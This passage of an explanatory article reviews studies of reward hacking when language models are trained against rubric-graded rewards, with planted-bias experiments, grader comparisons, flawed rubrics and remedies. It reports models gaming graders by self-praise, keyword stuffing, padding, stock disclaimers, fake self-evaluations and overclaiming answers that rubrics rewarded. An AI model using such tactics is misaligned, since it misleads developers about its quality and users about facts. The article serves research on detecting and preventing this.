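Bias is credit for anything other than quality, such as length or flattery. A score lift measures bias if the gaming strategy leaves an answer's quality unchanged. Noise is random error, which averages out over many answers. Wang and colleagues define gaming as a rise in average bias during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. A model that pads its answers but also improves them is not gaming by this definition, even though it gets some undeserved credit.

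Suppose a grader adds 0.5 to the score of any answer that contains self-praise, and a model writes these four answers to one question. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out noise.

| Answer | True quality | Bias | Score | Score minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Fair | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Weak | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Weak, with self-praise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.30 |

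Only the self-praising answer becomes more likely. The good answer gains nothing, although it would have gained the most from an unbiased grader.

Suppose that 5 percent of answers contain self-praise at the start of training, and average quality is 0.55. The average score is 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.575. Later, 80 percent contain self-praise and average quality has fallen to 0.50, so the average score is 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.5, or 0.90. A developer who saw only the scores would think the training was going very well.

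### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody can tell how much of a reward comes from true quality and how much from the grader's biases, because true quality is unknown and a grader has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues got around this by adding a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used the larger Qwen3.5-27B to score each answer against its rubric from 0 to 1. The larger model also checked each answer for a single feature, which added 0.5 to the score if present. The feature was certain words, a polite tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. The researchers ran the experiment with each feature on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, for a total of eight runs.

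The model gamed the grader in six of them. The last column of the table compares good and bad answers from the first 60 training steps. A value of 1 means both were equally likely to contain the feature, and a lower value means good answers were less likely to contain it.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which gaming began | Odds ratio, good to bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite tone | 68 | 1.02 |
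| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

On both tasks, gaming began sooner when the feature was more common in good answers. Three runs per task is limited evidence, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. When training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features that usually come with them. Self-praise appeared mostly in bad answers at first, so it was not reinforced in this way. If this holds in general, models will first exploit the features that look most like reasonable proxies for quality, as length does in student essays.

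When certain words earned the bonus, the model stuffed its instruction-following answers with forms of "empower" and ended its health answers with phrases like "feel free". When self-praise earned it, the model added notes saying how well it had met the request.

Gaming also damaged the model's abilities. On a separate instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 percent before training, 33.3 percent after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 percent after training with the self-praise bonus. On health questions, the three scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

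A bonus worth half the scale is large, but a smaller one had a similar effect. In the run that rewarded certain words on health questions, cutting the bonus to 0.3 only delayed gaming from step 91 to step 133.

Wang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B's rubric score, without the bonus, as their measure of true quality. Two of them hand-graded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095. Large errors are therefore unlikely, but the measure would still count any smaller bias Qwen3.5-27B already had as quality.

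### Weak and strong graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies the biases that graders already have. Researchers at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a cheap, weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then regraded the answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

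With the weak grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong grader, it didn't rise, staying between 15 and 28 percent. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase under the weak grader as the original 7-billion-parameter model, so a more capable model was no less likely to game that grader.

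Another test used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The model scored 0.214 before training. Training with the weak grader raised its score to a peak of 0.293, but further training lowered it to 0.277, still above where it started. Training with the strong grader raised the score to 0.319, and it stayed close to that.

The panel might make the same errors as the graders, so the researchers compared both with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgements in each field. On a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight, panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong grader scored 80, and the weak grader scored 76 in one field and 75 in the other. Because the strong grader was as accurate as the panel, the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit given in the strong grader's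 runs. The answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained against these graders, so it doesn't show how accurately the panel judges answers from models that had.

### Old tricks and new ones

Most of the tactics the models learned resemble those students and coaches had already found. Answers to medical questions became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that every answer from their unmodified setup ran to the length limit late in training on science questions. Many consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, much like the Brooklyn College essays built from the same connectives.

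Stock phrases also reappeared in the models' answers. In the medical run with the strong grader, the model met 26 percent of the criteria that required a safety disclaimer before training and 60 percent afterwards. For criteria that required a specific fact, the share rose only from 21 to 34 percent. Advice to see a doctor is often appropriate, but it fits almost any medical question and can be given without knowing the answer.

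Models sometimes claim to have met a criterion even when no bias has been planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2025 study by Yun He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool a grader.

Many of the graders' mistakes came from giving credit for superficial coverage. The Scale AI researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that the whole panel rejected. In 21 percent, the grader had checked only that the answer was on the right topic. In another 18 percent, it had inferred a claim that the answer never made. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

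In the largest group, 33 percent, the grader gave credit to an answer that had only one of the two things the criterion required. This mistake has no close counterpart among the older cases because earlier essay scorers did not take criteria as input. The polite closings in Wang and colleagues' experiment are also a new way to earn marks, since e-rater had no measure of friendliness.

### When the rubric is at fault

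A model can also raise its score even when the grader applies the rubric correctly, if the rubric leaves something out or rewards the wrong thing. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a question asks for the capital of France, and the rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris. An answer that says Paris is in Asia gets full marks.

The medical run with the strong grader had a larger gap of this kind. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to those from before training on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The likely reason is that about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less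 than 9 percent rewarded correctness or the absence of faults.

The instructions for the comparison without a rubric probably exaggerated the reversal, because they required the panel to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The fall in overall quality was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, at 0.24 points.

Some rubrics explicitly require keyword stuffing. Yang, Guo and colleagues reproduce one for a question about a common elbow injury in small children. It requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity" and two technical names for the injury, each at least twice. Even a perfect grader would have to take marks off a clear answer in plain words.

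In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often rubrics written by language models reward dishonest answers. They built 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to say that the evidence is insufficient. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using evidence that includes no prevention trials. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", although a lack of trials doesn't show a lack of effect. Claude Opus then read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. That answer gave the probability as 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

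Across 11 rubric-writing models and 150 of the tasks, a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one between 8 and 26 percent of the time. Nobody trained a model on these rubrics. The attacking model could read them, whereas a model in training normally sees only the question and has to find the rubric's gaps by trial and error.

In this study, Claude Opus 5 decided which answers were dishonest, using a list of permitted and forbidden claims for each task that one of the authors had checked. Qin and colleagues also kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model that checked for dishonesty. Opus 5 flagged 33 percent of the answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67 percent and GPT-5.6-sol 76 percent. The other two models flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged. Either Opus 5 missed many dishonest answers or the others were too strict, and the study doesn't show which.

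### What the remedies achieved

A stronger grader helps with both problems, though it can't fix a gap in the rubric. In the Scale AI study, it reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four-fifths on science questions. The main obstacle is cost. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, only for periodic checks.

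Yang, Guo and colleagues propose their own remedy, Rubric Dropout, which keeps the cheap grader. At each training step, the program removes a random share of each rubric's criteria and scores all the answers to a question on the rest. Suppose two answers each lead their group by three points, one because a trick satisfies a single three-point criterion and the other because it satisfies three one-point criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability one half, both keep an average lead of 1.5 points. But the answer with the trick loses its lead half the time, while the other loses its entire lead only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this unreliability slows the learning of tricks, but they offer this as an intuition and haven't established it.

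They tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on questions outside the training data. The table shows the average percentage score that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training.

| Criteria removed | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 20% | 28.7 | – |
| 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 40% | 28.5 | – |
| 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |
| 60% | 27.7 | – |

The researchers recommend removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria. The medical results only weakly support that range, since 40 percent did slightly worse than 20 percent and nearly every figure comes from a single run. The one medical run they repeated, with the 4-billion-parameter model and half the criteria removed, scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. Chance could therefore explain all the medical differences in the table. The science results are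 more convincing, because dropout raised scores at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Removing similar criteria together, so that no near-copy of a dropped criterion kept rewarding the same trick, added another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

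Sonnet alone judged quality in these comparisons, and no humans checked its scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that a constant bias in Sonnet couldn't make its scores fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. But if some of the same tricks also inflated Sonnet's scores, the real decline in quality would be larger than the measured one.

*Rubric Armor* describes a method for repairing rubrics before training starts. A language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, confirms in a separate step that the answer is bad, and then revises the rubric to catch the fault. This repeats for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one attempt. When the model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7 percent.

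Training on the repaired rubrics also produced better models, but the gain varied by model. On a test that adjusts for answer length, a model with 3 billion parameters won 24.3 percent of comparisons after training on the repaired rubrics and 18.2 percent after training on the one-attempt rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4 and 41.7 percent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less gaming. GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, and a smaller version of the same model had graded answers against the rubrics, so the two may well share some biases.

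Developers can also add criteria that penalize gaming, as He and colleagues proposed after seeing the self-evaluations. None of the five studies described here measured how such criteria affect training. A fixed list of penalties covers only tricks that someone has already seen, so it probably has the same weakness as the BABEL detector.

In the closest measurement, Qin and colleagues told rubric-writing models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalize overclaiming. On 45 especially hard tasks, the share of rubrics that rewarded a dishonest answer fell from 67 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 36 to 22 percent for Claude Opus 5. Only the change for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. Rubrics that followed each task's list of permitted and forbidden claims never rewarded a dishonest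 answer. Specific criteria therefore worked much better than a general warning, but someone had to determine in advance which claims an honest answer could make.

If prevention fails, a developer can watch for gaming and stop the training. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training and looks for habits that have spread. It found the gaming in all six runs where it occurred, without being told what to look for, and its estimates of when the gaming began were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed three of the six, presumably because one polite closing looks harmless until nearly every answer has one. The researchers didn't test the agent on the two runs without gaming, so its false alarm rate is unknown.
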